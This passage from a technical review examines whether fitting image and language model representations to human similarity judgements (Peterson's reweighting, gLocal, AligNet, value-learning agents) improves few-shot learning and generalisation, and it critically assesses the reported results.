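sᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖ fᵢₖ fⱼₖ

where fᵢₖ is the network's value for feature k in picture i. In the raw network every weight wₖ is 1. The researchers left the features alone and fitted only the weights, with a penalty on large ones. The method resembles INDSCAL, except that one set of weights serves everybody. The table shows how much of the variation in the ratings each version explains.

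| Set | Raw features | Fitted, new pairs | Fitted, new pictures | Reliability of the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 58% | 84% | 74% | 90% |
| Automobiles | 51% | 79% | 58% | 83% |
| Fruits | 27% | 53% | 36% | 57% |
| Furniture | 19% | 67% | 35% | 65% |
| Mixed | 37% | 72% | 54% | 70% |
| Vegetables | 27% | 52% | 35% | 62% |

The test on new pairs overstates the fit, because both pictures in a held-out pair also appear in many training pairs and the weights can adapt to those pictures. When Peterson and colleagues kept whole pictures out of training, the average gain over the raw features fell from 31 points to 12, though every set still improved.

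The fit did not carry over from one category to another. The researchers applied the weights from each set to the other five, and in all 30 combinations they did worse than the raw features. Weights fitted to fruits explained 14% of the variation in the animal ratings, compared with 58% for the raw features. Weights fitted to animals explained only 2% of the variation in the furniture ratings. A feature that responds to colour may matter a lot for fruits and hardly at all for cars. Each set also covers such a small range of images that it gives information about only a few of the 4,096 weights. The proofs on shared features have the same limit, since they don't cover directions in which the training inputs don't vary.

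Fitting the same weights to all six sets together raised the explained variation from 30% to 60%. Peterson and colleagues also report using five sets to predict the sixth, with results between 53% and 63%, which would be strong evidence of transfer to a new category. But these figures are odd, because the 63% for fruits is higher than the 53% achieved by weights fitted to the fruit ratings themselves. The result is also lowest when animals, the easiest set to predict, are left out, and highest when fruits or vegetables, the two hardest, are left out. One would expect this order if the figures described the fit to the five training sets instead of the prediction for the sixth.

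A second experiment tested the fitted weights on a different task. The researchers used either the raw or the fitted similarities to divide new pictures from each category into two, three or four groups. Participants then learned by trial and error which picture belonged to which group. Groups based on the fitted similarities were easier to learn (p < 0.0001). When the researchers used older, hand-designed image features instead of the network's, fitting made the groups harder to learn. Fitting can therefore help one representation and harm another, as later work also found with neural networks.

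### A plain linear fit and what it throws away

Later researchers used a much broader set of pictures called THINGS, with one photograph for each of 1,854 everyday objects. People saw three pictures at a time and chose the odd one out. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) fitted a linear map from a network's features to these choices. The map improved agreement with people on objects left out of the fit, and on two other datasets for which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity.

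A year later, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, tested whether such a map also helps with other tasks. They used 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people. If xᵢ is the network's description of picture i, the map replaces it with Wxᵢ + b, where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. The similarity Sᵢⱼ is the product of two mapped descriptions, multiplied number by number and added up. The model's probability that i and j are the closest pair among i, j and k is

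P(i, j) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)]

The alignment loss is the average of −log P over the pairs that people judged closest. The plain fit (the paper's "naive transform") minimises this loss plus λ‖W‖², a penalty on large weights.

The problem arises because three objects picked at random usually differ in broad ways, such as whether they are animals or tools, so hardly any answer depends on what distinguishes one breed of cat from another. The penalty shrinks every weight towards 0, and the answers do not counteract this for weights that matter only for fine distinctions.

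A classifier trained on the new features could in principle undo the shrinking. Suppose the map shrinks the direction that separates tabby from Siamese cats to a hundredth of its size. The classifier then needs a weight 100 times as large, which makes the usual penalty on that weight's square 10,000 times as large. With thousands of labelled cats, the better fit to the data could outweigh this penalty, but with five pictures of each breed it probably wouldn't.

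Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the map mainly on CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with captions. The table shows results for three of these models, with their training data in brackets. Agreement is odd-one-out accuracy on held-out objects, which has a ceiling of about 67%. Few-shot accuracy is the average over six classification tasks with five labelled examples per class. The last column is the average over ten anomaly detection tests. The gLocal rows show results for the improved method described below.

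| Model | Version | Agreement with people | Few-shot accuracy | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 (WIT) | Original | 52.8% | 53.1% | 89.7% |
| | Plain fit | 59.9% | 41.2% | 90.8% |
| | gLocal | 59.9% | 55.0% | 91.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (WIT) | Original | 46.7% | 67.7% | 90.2% |
| | Plain fit | 60.1% | 47.6% | 92.8% |
| | gLocal | 60.1% | 69.9% | 95.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (LAION-2B) | Original | 47.5% | 71.1% | 94.8% |
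| | Plain fit | 60.5% | 50.7% | 93.1% |
| | gLocal | 60.4% | 72.3% | 96.7% |

The plain fit raised agreement with human judgements by 7 to 13 points but lowered few-shot accuracy by 12 to 20. It did less harm to anomaly detection, which improved in two of the three models. Muttenthaler and colleagues also compared each picture's nearest neighbour among 50,000 ImageNet photographs before and after the plain fit, and it stayed the same for only 12.2% of pictures. The fitted features seemed to ignore pose, colour and the number of objects in a picture. A robot that has to pick up a mug by its handle would lack the pose information it needs, even if its features matched people's odd-one-out choices well.

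### Keeping near neighbours together

The first repair changes the penalty. Instead of pulling W towards 0, it pulls W towards a uniform scaling of the original features:

λ‖W − mI‖²

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every feature unchanged, and m is the average of the diagonal entries of W. Suppose W is diagonal with two entries, 3 for a direction that people's answers depend on and w for one they don't. The old penalty is 9 + w², which is smallest when w is 0. The new penalty is (3 − w)²/2, which is smallest when w is 3, so it favours keeping the unused direction's size relative to the used one.

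The second repair adds a local loss, computed on ImageNet pictures that need no human answers. For each picture, it turns the original similarities to all other pictures into shares that add up to 1:

qᵢⱼ = exp(Sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(Sᵢₖ/τ)

A small τ gives nearly all the weight to the closest pictures. The mapped features produce shares q′ᵢⱼ in the same way, and the loss is the average of −qᵢⱼ log q′ᵢⱼ over all pairs.

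Suppose a picture has similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 to three others, and τ is 0.1. The shares are about 73%, 27% and 0.02%. If the map swaps the similarities of the two near neighbours, the picture's loss rises from 0.58 to 1.05. If it lowers the distant picture's similarity from 0.1 to −0.3, the loss changes by less than 0.001. The map can therefore rearrange distant groups of pictures to fit people's answers with little effect on the loss, but disturbing near neighbours increases it substantially.

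The full method, the gLocal transform, minimises

(1 − α) · alignment loss + α · local loss + λ‖W − mI‖²

Muttenthaler and colleagues chose α and λ by agreement with people, so the other tasks had no influence on the choice. The map kept the nearest neighbour of 76.3% of the pictures and lost almost none of its agreement with people. Most of the benefit comes from the first, simpler repair. On its own, it kept the nearest neighbour of 73.7% of the pictures, and average few-shot accuracy for the CLIP models was within 0.6 points of the full method's.

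The transform also generalised to other people's judgements. For the CLIP ViT-L/14 model trained on WIT, it raised the rank correlation with Peterson and colleagues' similarity ratings from 0.26 to 0.69. Those ratings came from different people, who judged different pictures and used a numerical scale instead of choosing an odd one out.

### Which tasks and models gained

The few-shot gains were largest where the classes were broad. In the Entity-13 task, models sort ImageNet pictures into 13 general groups and are tested on kinds of object absent from the training examples. The same CLIP model improved on this task from 65.3% to 71.9%. It gained 0.8 points on the 100 narrow classes of CIFAR-100 and 0.4 points on textures. The two CLIP models trained on LAION data lost between 0.5 and 1.1 points on these last two tasks.

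In anomaly detection, too, fitting to human judgements helps more with broad classes. The detector is given pictures of one class and scores each new picture by its average distance from the five nearest of them. Performance is measured as the chance that a picture from outside the class scores higher than one from inside it, so guessing gives 50%. In one test the class was a broad group from CIFAR-100, with three of its five subclasses in the training pictures and the other two in the test. Fitting raised the performance of CLIP ViT-L/14 (WIT) from 73.7% to 87.1%.

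The broad groups in these tasks put things of the same kind together, and people's choices on THINGS also mainly reflect what kind of thing an object is. So although nobody answered questions about these tasks, the tests depend on a distinction the models could already learn from the THINGS judgements. The results give less reason to expect gains on tasks that depend on position, distance or force, which matter to a robot.

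Muttenthaler and colleagues applied gLocal to four models trained only to classify ImageNet pictures, and the models mostly got worse. All four improved at few-shot learning on Entity-13, with the largest gain from 49.3% to 59.2%. But on four of the other five few-shot tasks, every model lost accuracy. VGG-16's accuracy at recognising scenes fell from 37.1% to 29.9%. In the standard and shifted anomaly tests, 35 of the 36 results for these models were lower than before, some by seven points or more.

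The researchers suspect that these networks lack the concepts people use to organise objects. A linear map can only stretch, shrink and mix the features a network already has. If those features do not separate food from other things, no weighting of them will, and forcing a match to human judgements may discard features that are useful for other tasks.

One control suggests that the content of people's answers matters. In each triplet, the researchers replaced the chosen odd one out with one of the other two objects at random, then fitted the map in the same way. For all the CLIP models, the resulting features performed slightly worse than the original ones and much worse than gLocal. This shows only that people's answers work better than wrong ones. Fitting a map to ready-made broad categories would have shown whether people's answers add anything beyond those categories.

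### AligNet: a teacher that imitates people

A linear map leaves the network unchanged. Retraining every layer could teach a network concepts it lacks, but it requires far more judgements than people have given. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, therefore trained one model to imitate people's judgements and used it to generate judgements in their place. They call the method AligNet.

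The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a large model trained on images and captions. A linear map raised its odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%. The fit uses the new gLocal penalty but not the local loss. It also changes what the teacher has to match, because a single choice does not show how close the decision was. Most people agree on the odd one out among a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but they could disagree about a knife, a table and a candelabra.

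To recover this uncertainty, the researchers used a statistical model of the THINGS answers. It describes each object by a few dimensions, with a mean and a variance for each, and can estimate how the choices in any triplet of these objects would divide. The teacher's map then minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Σ p log(p / q)

where p is the estimated human probability of each choice and q is the teacher's. Suppose people would split 50%, 30% and 20%. A teacher that gives 90%, 5% and 5% prefers the same object, but its divergence is 0.52. The divergence is 0 only when the two splits are the same. Muttenthaler and colleagues call this step uncertainty distillation.

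Next, the researchers used the teacher's adjusted features to group ImageNet pictures into clusters. They drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for each triplet. They then retrained other models, the students, to reproduce those probabilities. A penalty on changes to the students' parameters helped preserve what these models had already learned.

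Some of the student models had learned to classify ImageNet pictures, others to write captions or match them to images, and two, DINOv1 and DINOv2, had learned from images without labels. Despite these differences, all of them ended up with similar agreement with people's judgements on THINGS. For ViT-B, an ImageNet classifier, agreement rose from 34.9%, barely above guessing, to 60.5%. A linear map fitted directly to people's answers had raised it only to 45.5%. The same kind of map raised DINOv2's agreement to 60.5%, which is consistent with the suspicion that ImageNet classifiers lack some of the concepts people use.

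### The Levels dataset

Random triplets mainly test broad distinctions, so Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new dataset, Levels, of odd-one-out choices from 473 people. Coarse triplets show pictures from three different categories, fine triplets show three pictures from one category, and class-boundary triplets show two pictures from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet, and the researchers scored each model against the majority choice.

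The table gives the results for two students. The "unaligned teacher" columns come from a control in which the researchers skipped the human judgements and trained the students on the teacher's original similarities.

| Triplets | ViT-B, original | ViT-B, unaligned teacher | ViT-B, AligNet | DINOv2, original | DINOv2, unaligned teacher | DINOv2, AligNet | One person against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
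| Coarse | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0% | 57.0% | 60.0% | 57.7% | 55.3% | 62.2% | 65.9% |
| Class boundary | 88.7% | 91.7% | 94.0% | 89.7% | 88.5% | 93.5% | 89.2% |

The last column shows how often one person's choice matched the majority of the others. A model can score above this figure, which the paper calls the noise ceiling, because the majority's choice is more stable than one person's. A model that has learned the typical answer can therefore match the majority more often than most individuals do. The students' scores on coarse triplets show that they predict the majority's choices well, but don't measure how well they predict the choices of someone who regularly disagrees with the majority.

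Most students also improved on fine triplets, although the THINGS questions concerned broad differences. DINOv1 was the exception, staying at 62.9%. The students' uncertainty also became more like that of humans, in that it was higher for triplets that people took longer to decide.

Levels tests transfer to new people as well as new pictures, because none of its answers were used to train the teacher. But the statistical model and the teacher both represent a single average person. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that representations may differ systematically between individuals and cultures. Colón and Rogers found such differences when they mapped each person's representations separately, and AligNet has no person-specific head to model them.

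### Few examples and shifted data

To test the retrained student models on other tasks, Muttenthaler and colleagues froze each one and fitted a new linear classifier to it. With one labelled image per class, AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The datasets ranged from bird species to types of scene. DINOv2's accuracy at classifying pet breeds rose to 2.7 times its earlier value.

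AligNet also helped when the test pictures differed from the training pictures. Every model improved on all four BREEDS benchmarks, which include Entity-13. In these benchmarks, a classifier might learn to recognise dogs from pictures of Dalmatians and schnauzers and then be tested on poodles. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points.

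A network trained from scratch on AligNet alone did as well on the BREEDS test Entity-13, and on the similar Entity-30, as students that had ordinary training first. But with one example per class on ImageNet, it reached only about 27% accuracy, while a SigLIP student of the same size reached 56%. The BREEDS results therefore come close to directly testing what the teacher's triplets contain, whereas few-shot learning depends heavily on abilities learned from other training.

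Some results got worse after fitting. Two SigLIP models lost a little accuracy on blurred or noisy pictures and on drawings and sculptures of familiar objects. DINOv1 became worse at predicting which of two distorted image patches people find closer to the original. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger model, gained in most few-shot tests but gained nothing or lost accuracy on several altered versions of ImageNet. Among the models trained on images and captions, the better a model was to begin with, the less it gained. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the gains may not carry over to stronger models.

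### How much people's answers contributed

Learning from a strong teacher could have improved the students even without human judgements, so the control uses a teacher that was not aligned to them. On coarse Levels triplets, this unaligned teacher accounts for nearly two thirds of ViT-B's gain. DINOv2 got worse with it, so its whole gain depends on the human judgements.

Aligning the teacher with human judgements improved few-shot learning only a little. Students of the unaligned teacher came close to those of the aligned one in one-shot accuracy, and Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the teacher and the training method. Students of the aligned teacher still did better in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset (p < 0.01). The choice of triplets mattered more. Random triplets gave consistently and substantially worse students than triplets drawn from clusters,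 and triplets drawn using ImageNet's category labels worked as well as those from clusters.

The researchers see suggestive evidence that the human judgements matter more on shifted data. On Entity-30, some students did better than the teacher they had learned from, and the teacher itself improved when retrained on AligNet. These gains could also come from the cluster-based triplets, which both the students and the retrained teacher received.

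The human judgements had a clearer effect on which pictures the models represented as similar. The researchers picked the 200 pairs of same-category pictures whose similarity differed most between an aligned and an unaligned student, and asked 49 new people to rate their similarity. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the aligned student's similarities and −0.12 with the unaligned student's. Every participant gave higher ratings on average to the pairs that were more similar in the aligned student's representations. However, the researchers told participants to judge by content and ignore superficial visual features, so the ratings could not reveal whether some people would normally group pictures by colour or style.

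Muttenthaler and colleagues also retrained the students directly on people's answers, without the teacher model. With almost every setting, one-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell below that of the original model. These students also agreed less with held-out human answers than AligNet students did, even with a strong penalty on changes to their parameters. The millions of answers covered only 1,854 pictures, so the network overfit to those pictures and lost some of its ability to handle others.

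## Whether closer agreement with people means better learning of new tasks

Fitting image models to human judgements improved few-shot learning in some cases and harmed it in others. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, instead measured how closely 491 existing image models agree with people and checked whether those that agree more also learn new tasks from fewer examples. They first used information theory to predict a U-shaped relationship, in which models that agree with people very often or very rarely learn best and those in between learn worst.

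### Why the theory predicts a U

Sucholutsky and Griffiths define alignment as the share of questions of the form "is picture A closer to B than to C?" that a person and a model answer the same way. For 120 pictures there are 842,520 such questions, and two unrelated representations agree on about half of them.

The argument imagines a game between a teacher, Alice, and a learner, Bob. Both know the same n objects, but only Alice can see a new one. She tells Bob where it belongs by answering questions about which of two familiar objects it is closer to. Bob interprets each answer in his own representation. If the two disagree on a share ε of triplets, then from Bob's point of view each answer has a probability ε of being reversed. Engineers call this a binary symmetric channel, and the useful information per answer, in bits, is

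C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

When Alice and Bob agree perfectly, Bob needs on the order of d · log n answers to place the object, where d is the number of dimensions. When they don't, he needs 1/C times as many.

| Agreement | Information per answer | Answers needed, relative to perfect agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
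| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |

The lower half of the table mirrors the upper half because a reliable error is informative. If Bob knows that 90% of Alice's answers are reversed, he can reverse them all and be right 90% of the time. This applies to few-shot learning because a label can be turned into triplets. Labelling a picture "cat", for example, implies that it is closer to other cats than to dogs. A learner that needs fewer triplets therefore needs fewer labelled pictures.

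The theory treats every disagreement as random noise, so it makes medium alignment look worse than it has to be. Suppose a model stores everything people use to tell animals apart, along with unrelated numbers that vary far more. The model's distances between animals depend almost entirely on the unrelated numbers, so it agrees with people on about half of the triplets. According to the theory, this model can learn nothing from people's answers. But with enough labelled examples, a classifier fitted to its features can put weight on the useful numbers and ignore the rest. A poorly aligned model can therefore do well even if its answers aren't reversed.

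An experiment in which machines taught people gives some support to the prediction that close agreement helps. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024), 480 participants learned categories from labelled examples, and they generally learned better when the teacher's representation was closer to theirs. Students whose teacher made no errors but had an alignment of 0.3 did about as well as students whose teacher had a 40% error rate and an alignment of 0.8.

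### The evidence from 491 image models

Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured models' alignment with people using the six sets of photographs and similarity ratings that Peterson and colleagues had collected. They tested few-shot learning on CIFAR-100, with between one and 80 labelled examples per class. The five most aligned models learned best at every number of examples, and the five least aligned generally did better than the five closest to average alignment.

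The same order appeared in robustness tests. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each group, chosen by triplet agreement, classified correctly.

| Test pictures | Most aligned | Closest to average | Least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A: photographs that fool most models | 44.6 | 18.4 | 30.0 |
| ImageNet-R: paintings, toys, statues | 54.3 | 41.8 | 50.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch: black-and-white sketches | 40.3 | 29.9 | 37.0 |

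The researchers tested for a U-shaped relationship across all 491 models by correlating each model's squared distance from the average alignment with its performance, after adjusting for ImageNet accuracy. The correlations were positive, meaning that models with unusually high or low alignment tended to perform better than those near the average. Alignment predicted about 20% of the variation in one-shot learning on CIFAR-100, but only 1% to 6% of the variation in robustness (correlations of 0.11 to 0.24). The link with few-shot learning was weaker for pictures of clothing and weakest for handwritten digits, which look least like the photographs used to measure alignment.

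This test doesn't match the theory, which puts the bottom of the U at 50% agreement regardless of the sample's average. A model that agrees with people on 60% of triplets gains nothing from reversing its answers, even if most other models score 70%. The least aligned models fit the theory only if they disagree with people on most triplets. Otherwise, the theory predicts they will learn worst.

A correlation between accuracy and squared distance from the average alignment can also suggest a U-shaped relationship where there is none. Suppose four models have an alignment of 0.1, a fifth has 0.6, and accuracy rises linearly with alignment. The average alignment is 0.2, so the squared distance is 0.01 for each of the first four models and 0.16 for the fifth. Squared distance then correlates perfectly with accuracy, even though none of the poorly aligned models does well.

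The comparison of groups is better evidence that some poorly aligned models do well, but each group has only five members. All four BEiT models in the collection combined very low alignment with strong few-shot learning, so they may make up most of the bottom group. BEiT models learn partly by filling in hidden parts of pictures. Their features may contain information about categories that simple distances between pictures don't show, as in the example of the unrelated numbers. In that case, the left side of the U reflects how one family of models was trained more than any general effect of low alignment.

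### Predicting how people learn

A model can learn a task well without learning it as people do. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) measured how well 86 pretrained models learned two tasks and how closely their learning matched people's. In the first task, 91 people saw 120 photographs from THINGS, one at a time, and guessed which of two cartoon dinosaurs would like each object as a gift. The dinosaurs' tastes depended on one hidden property of the object, either how metallic, how food-related or how animal-related it was. In the second task, 82 other people made 60 choices between pairs of photographs, and the reward rose with one of the same three properties. Participants never saw a photograph twice, so they had to generalise from the start.

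For each model, the researchers froze the representation and fitted a linear head to the pictures and correct answers that a participant had seen so far. The head then predicted the answer for the next picture. After every picture, they fitted it again. Finally, they checked how well these predictions accounted for what the participant chose, using McFadden's R²:

R² = 1 − (log loss of the model) / (log loss of random guessing)

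A model that assigns 70% probability to each choice a person makes has a log loss of 0.36, compared with 0.69 for guessing, and an R² of 0.49.

Predicting a person's choices is different from doing the task well. Suppose a participant makes two mistakes in ten trials. One model answers all ten correctly, and another answers eight correctly and makes the same two mistakes as the participant. The first model is more accurate, at 100% compared with 80%, but it predicts only eight of the participant's choices, while the second predicts all ten.

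Demircan and colleagues set the hidden rules in their experiment using features derived from people's similarity judgements, so those features should be nearly ideal for performing the tasks. Yet 16 of the 86 models predicted people's choices in the dinosaur task better than those features did, and seven did so in the reward task. Nearly all of these models were CLIP models.

The researchers also tested three sets of models that others had deliberately made more human-like. The first used Harmonization, which trains a classifier to rely on the parts of a picture that people consider important. The second used DreamSim, which is fitted to people's similarity judgements of synthetic images, and the third used gLocal. None of the three sets predicted people's choices consistently better than models with the same architecture and training data, and DreamSim predicted them worse. But Harmonization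 and gLocal raised accuracy on the tasks on average.

For gLocal, even the gain in accuracy is weak evidence of transfer to new tasks, because its training used odd-one-out judgements of THINGS objects, the same kind of data from which the hidden rules came. Its failure to predict choices consistently, despite this advantage, is more informative.

Part of the explanation may be that different measures of alignment rank models differently, so making a model more human-like in one respect can make it less so in another. Models that predicted choices in these learning tasks well also tended to match people's odd-one-out choices on THINGS (a rank correlation of 0.54) and, to a lesser extent, Peterson and colleagues' similarity ratings (0.35). But they tended to match people less well on which parts of a picture matter (−0.48), which is what Harmonization trains.

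### Learning which actions people approve of

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested language models on the tasks that come closest to learning a person's wishes. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a coin from a shopkeeper or paying for a cup of coffee. Twenty people rated every action from 0 to 100 for morality, and other groups of twenty rated the actions for nine other values, including honesty, fairness and compassion. Another 200 people judged how similar the actions were, giving more than 20 judgements for each of the 1,225 pairs.

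A simple learning agent then had to find the actions that people rate highly. At each of 1,000 steps, it picked one of ten actions offered and got a reward close to that action's average rating. One of 20 language models supplied the agent's representation, a fixed table of similarities between actions. Alignment, the rank correlation between that table and the human one, ranged from 0.06 to 0.40.

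The table of similarities determines how far the agent generalises from each reward. Suppose an agent has tried only stealing sweets, which was rated 40 points below average. In the simplest version of the method, it estimates the score for another action by multiplying −40 by the similarity between the two actions. If the similarity between stealing sweets and stealing money is 0.8, the estimate for stealing money is −32, and the agent will probably avoid it. If the similarity is 0.1, the estimate is only −4, and the agent may have to steal money to learn its rating. Wynn and colleagues call avoiding such mistakes while learning "safe exploration", and count an action as bad if its rating is below 50.

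The agents learned from 25 of the actions and then chose among the other 25 without further learning. The next table shows how alignment correlated with the results for five of the ten values. If alignment helps, the correlation should be positive for reward and negative for bad actions.

| Value | Reward while learning | Bad actions while learning | Reward on new actions | Bad actions on new actions |
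|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

Better-aligned agents tended to make better choices among new actions for every value except difficulty, which Wynn and colleagues suspect depends too much on each person's own abilities. The evidence that alignment makes exploration safer is weaker. For morality, integrity, compassion and loyalty, better-aligned agents took more bad actions while learning. Wynn and colleagues explain that these agents took more actions rated just below 50 but far fewer rated near 0. If so, counting bad actions is a poor measure of safety, because it treats actions rated 49 and 0 as equally bad.

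The reported p values also overstate the evidence. Nearly all are below 0.0001, even for a correlation of 0.13. A correlation that weak can't produce such a small p value with only 20 models, so the calculation must have treated each model's 100 runs as separate models.

Wynn and colleagues also changed alignment directly, which is stronger evidence than comparing models. They moved each language model's similarities step by step towards the human ones and left everything else unchanged. Every measure of performance improved for every model. In another experiment, they started from a perfect table of similarities and replaced some of its entries, and performance fell as alignment did. However, they had computed that table from the morality scores, so the agent started with something close to the answers.

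Even in the first of these experiments, the agent received people's comparisons of the "new" actions with the old ones. A robot or chatbot that encounters a truly new action has only its own estimate of how similar that action is to earlier ones. The experiment shows that correct similarities help, but it doesn't test whether a model that matches people on some actions also estimates similarities well for others.

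A control experiment used the number of characters in each description as the reward, instead of the ratings. An agent with length-based similarities earned an average of 80 while learning, compared with 70 for an agent with human similarities. When the reward was based on morality, the agent with human similarities earned 80 and the one with length-based similarities earned 44. Agreement with people is therefore useful for learning what people value, but less useful when the reward is unrelated to those values.

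Wynn and colleagues describe alignment as helpful but not sufficient for learning values safely. In their experiments, an agent with the full human similarities still took about 38 bad actions in 1,000 steps while learning morality. When nine language models chose actions directly from text, most took fewer than one bad action on average. The models' alignment had a correlation of only 0.10 with reward, probably because they had already learned in training which actions people condemn.

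All the ratings were averages over people, so the agents learned what a group approves of. The experiments don't test whether alignment with that group helps an agent learn the values of someone who disagrees with the group.

### What comparing models can and cannot show

Pretrained models differ in their training data, size and objective as well as in their alignment, and any of these can affect how well they learn. A correlation between alignment and learning across models can therefore mislead. In an invented example, two models trained on few pictures agree with people 50% and 54% of the time and have few-shot accuracies of 42% and 40%. Two trained on many pictures agree with people 58% and 62% of the time and have accuracies of 62% and 60%. Across all four models, the correlation between agreement and accuracy is 0.85, but within each pair, the model that agrees more with people is two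 points less accurate.

Several such common causes appear in the results of Sucholutsky and Griffiths. Training on a larger version of ImageNet first, or learning from another model's outputs, tended to raise both alignment and few-shot accuracy. But making a ResNet deeper improved only its alignment, while making a ResNet-RS, a related model, deeper improved only its few-shot learning. Adjusting for ImageNet accuracy removes only part of the problem, because it is a rough stand-in for data and training. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and one-shot learning of handwritten digits was 0.07.

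Demircan and colleagues found three properties that correlated with better predictions of people's choices across their models: clearer separation of object categories, features closer to the ones behind the hidden rules, and fewer effective dimensions. The pattern reversed when they compared models with the same architecture and training pictures but different objectives. Models trained with the CLIP objective predicted people's choices better than models trained with SimCLR, which learns from altered copies of the same picture, even though the SimCLR models scored better on all three properties. The control isn't perfect, since CLIP also learns from captions, which may contain information that the pictures don't.

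Whether closer agreement with people goes with better or worse performance depends on the models and the measure. In language models, *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) found closer agreement with people in larger models, in models trained on more text (r = 0.33) and in those trained to follow instructions. These changes usually improve performance too, so agreement and performance could be correlated even if neither affects the other. For image models, Muttenthaler and colleagues found in 2022 that scaling up ImageNet classifiers improved accuracy but did not consistently improve agreement with people. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found that larger models, longer training and stronger data augmentation, which usually improve classification, reduced agreement with people's ratings of distorted pictures.

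*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) found that vision models whose representations are closer to human brain activity also generalise better, but this is again a correlation between different models. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared nine AligNet models with the same models before retraining. After retraining, the models' accuracy on human triplet choices rose from 48.0% to 57.9%, and they better predicted activity in a brain area for object recognition. The study held the starting model fixed but did not measure how well the models learn new tasks.

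Experiments show that agreement with people alone can't explain few-shot accuracy. The same CLIP model agreed with people almost equally well after the plain fit and after gLocal, but its few-shot accuracy was very different. Muttenthaler and colleagues also found that the human judgements contributed little to AligNet's gain in one-shot learning.

Training a model to learn new tasks quickly may also make it agree more closely with people. Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, tested this without using human data in training. They froze four image models and trained a linear map on their features together with a small sequence model. In each training episode, the sequence model saw 120 pictures one after another and had to work out which hidden property, such as being a small animal, determined the answers. There were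 7,251 such properties. After training, the researchers discarded the sequence model and kept the map.

For all four models, the mapped features matched people's odd-one-out choices on THINGS and predicted their choices in the dinosaur task better than the original features did. In the reward task, they predicted people's choices better for two of the four. A control, which used a shared map with a separate head for each property, received the same pictures and answers but did not have to infer which property was in use. Its features were less human-like in most comparisons. If practice at learning new tasks makes a representation more human-like, models that learn quickly will tend to agree with people, even if raising agreement by other means does not improve their learning.

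The result depends on which tasks the model practises. These tasks were based on properties taken from CLIP, many of which resemble the categories people use. When Demircan and colleagues used properties such as textures and object parts instead, the model's features matched people less well in nearly all tests.

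## A test that separates shared from overfit representations

A representation fitted to the people and scenes in its training data can pass one test with new people and another with new scenes, yet fail when both change at once. The table compares nine of the experiments described so far. New prompts for a language model, or new photographs for an image model, take the place of a new room.

### What each experiment held out

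| Experiment | New person | New environment | New task | Frozen part | Strongest rival | Control or behaviour check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRL, user study | Yes, ten real people in turn | No | No | Representation | Untrained network | None |
| Feature traces | Partly: novices taught, an expert set the weights | Laptop moved, for one feature | New rewards | Taught features | Reward learned from whole demonstrations | Planned paths scored on the true reward |
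| RAPL, second robot arm | No | Another arm | No | Representation | RLHF with the same rankings | Behaviour compared with a policy trained on the true reward |
| LoRe, PRISM | Yes, 643 real people | Same dataset | No | Basis | One reward for everybody | None |
| Reward factorisation | Yes, simulated | New prompts, same dataset | No | Reward directions | One reward for everybody | None |
| Reward features | Yes, simulated | Same dataset | No | Features | Reward model of an average rater | That model with its last layer refitted to each user |
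| Reward Basis Decomposition | Yes, 60 real people | Another dataset, for the shared direction only | No | Basis and shared weights | Shared direction alone | Another user's direction, planted preferences |
| gLocal | Yes, but only their average | New photographs | Yes | Network and linear map | Original features | Map fitted to wrong answers |
| AligNet | Yes, but only their majority | New photographs | Yes | Retrained network | Original network | Network taught without human judgements |

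None of these experiments fitted a head to a new, real person and then tested it in a new environment. The two image studies changed people and pictures together, but they compared the model with a typical answer instead of fitting a head to each person. Shenfeld and colleagues changed users and prompts together, but language models simulated the users. No experiment with personal heads changed the person, the environment and the task at once.

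In the closest case with real people, Eldagla and colleagues fitted a direction to PRISM and tested it on Community Alignment, where the people, prompts and responses were all new. The direction did badly there, but to find out which change was responsible, researchers would also need results from tests that change only one of the three.

We propose the design below to separate shared from overfit representations. It combines precautions from these experiments with older methods from psychology. None of the studies in the table ran it in full.

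### A grid of people and rooms

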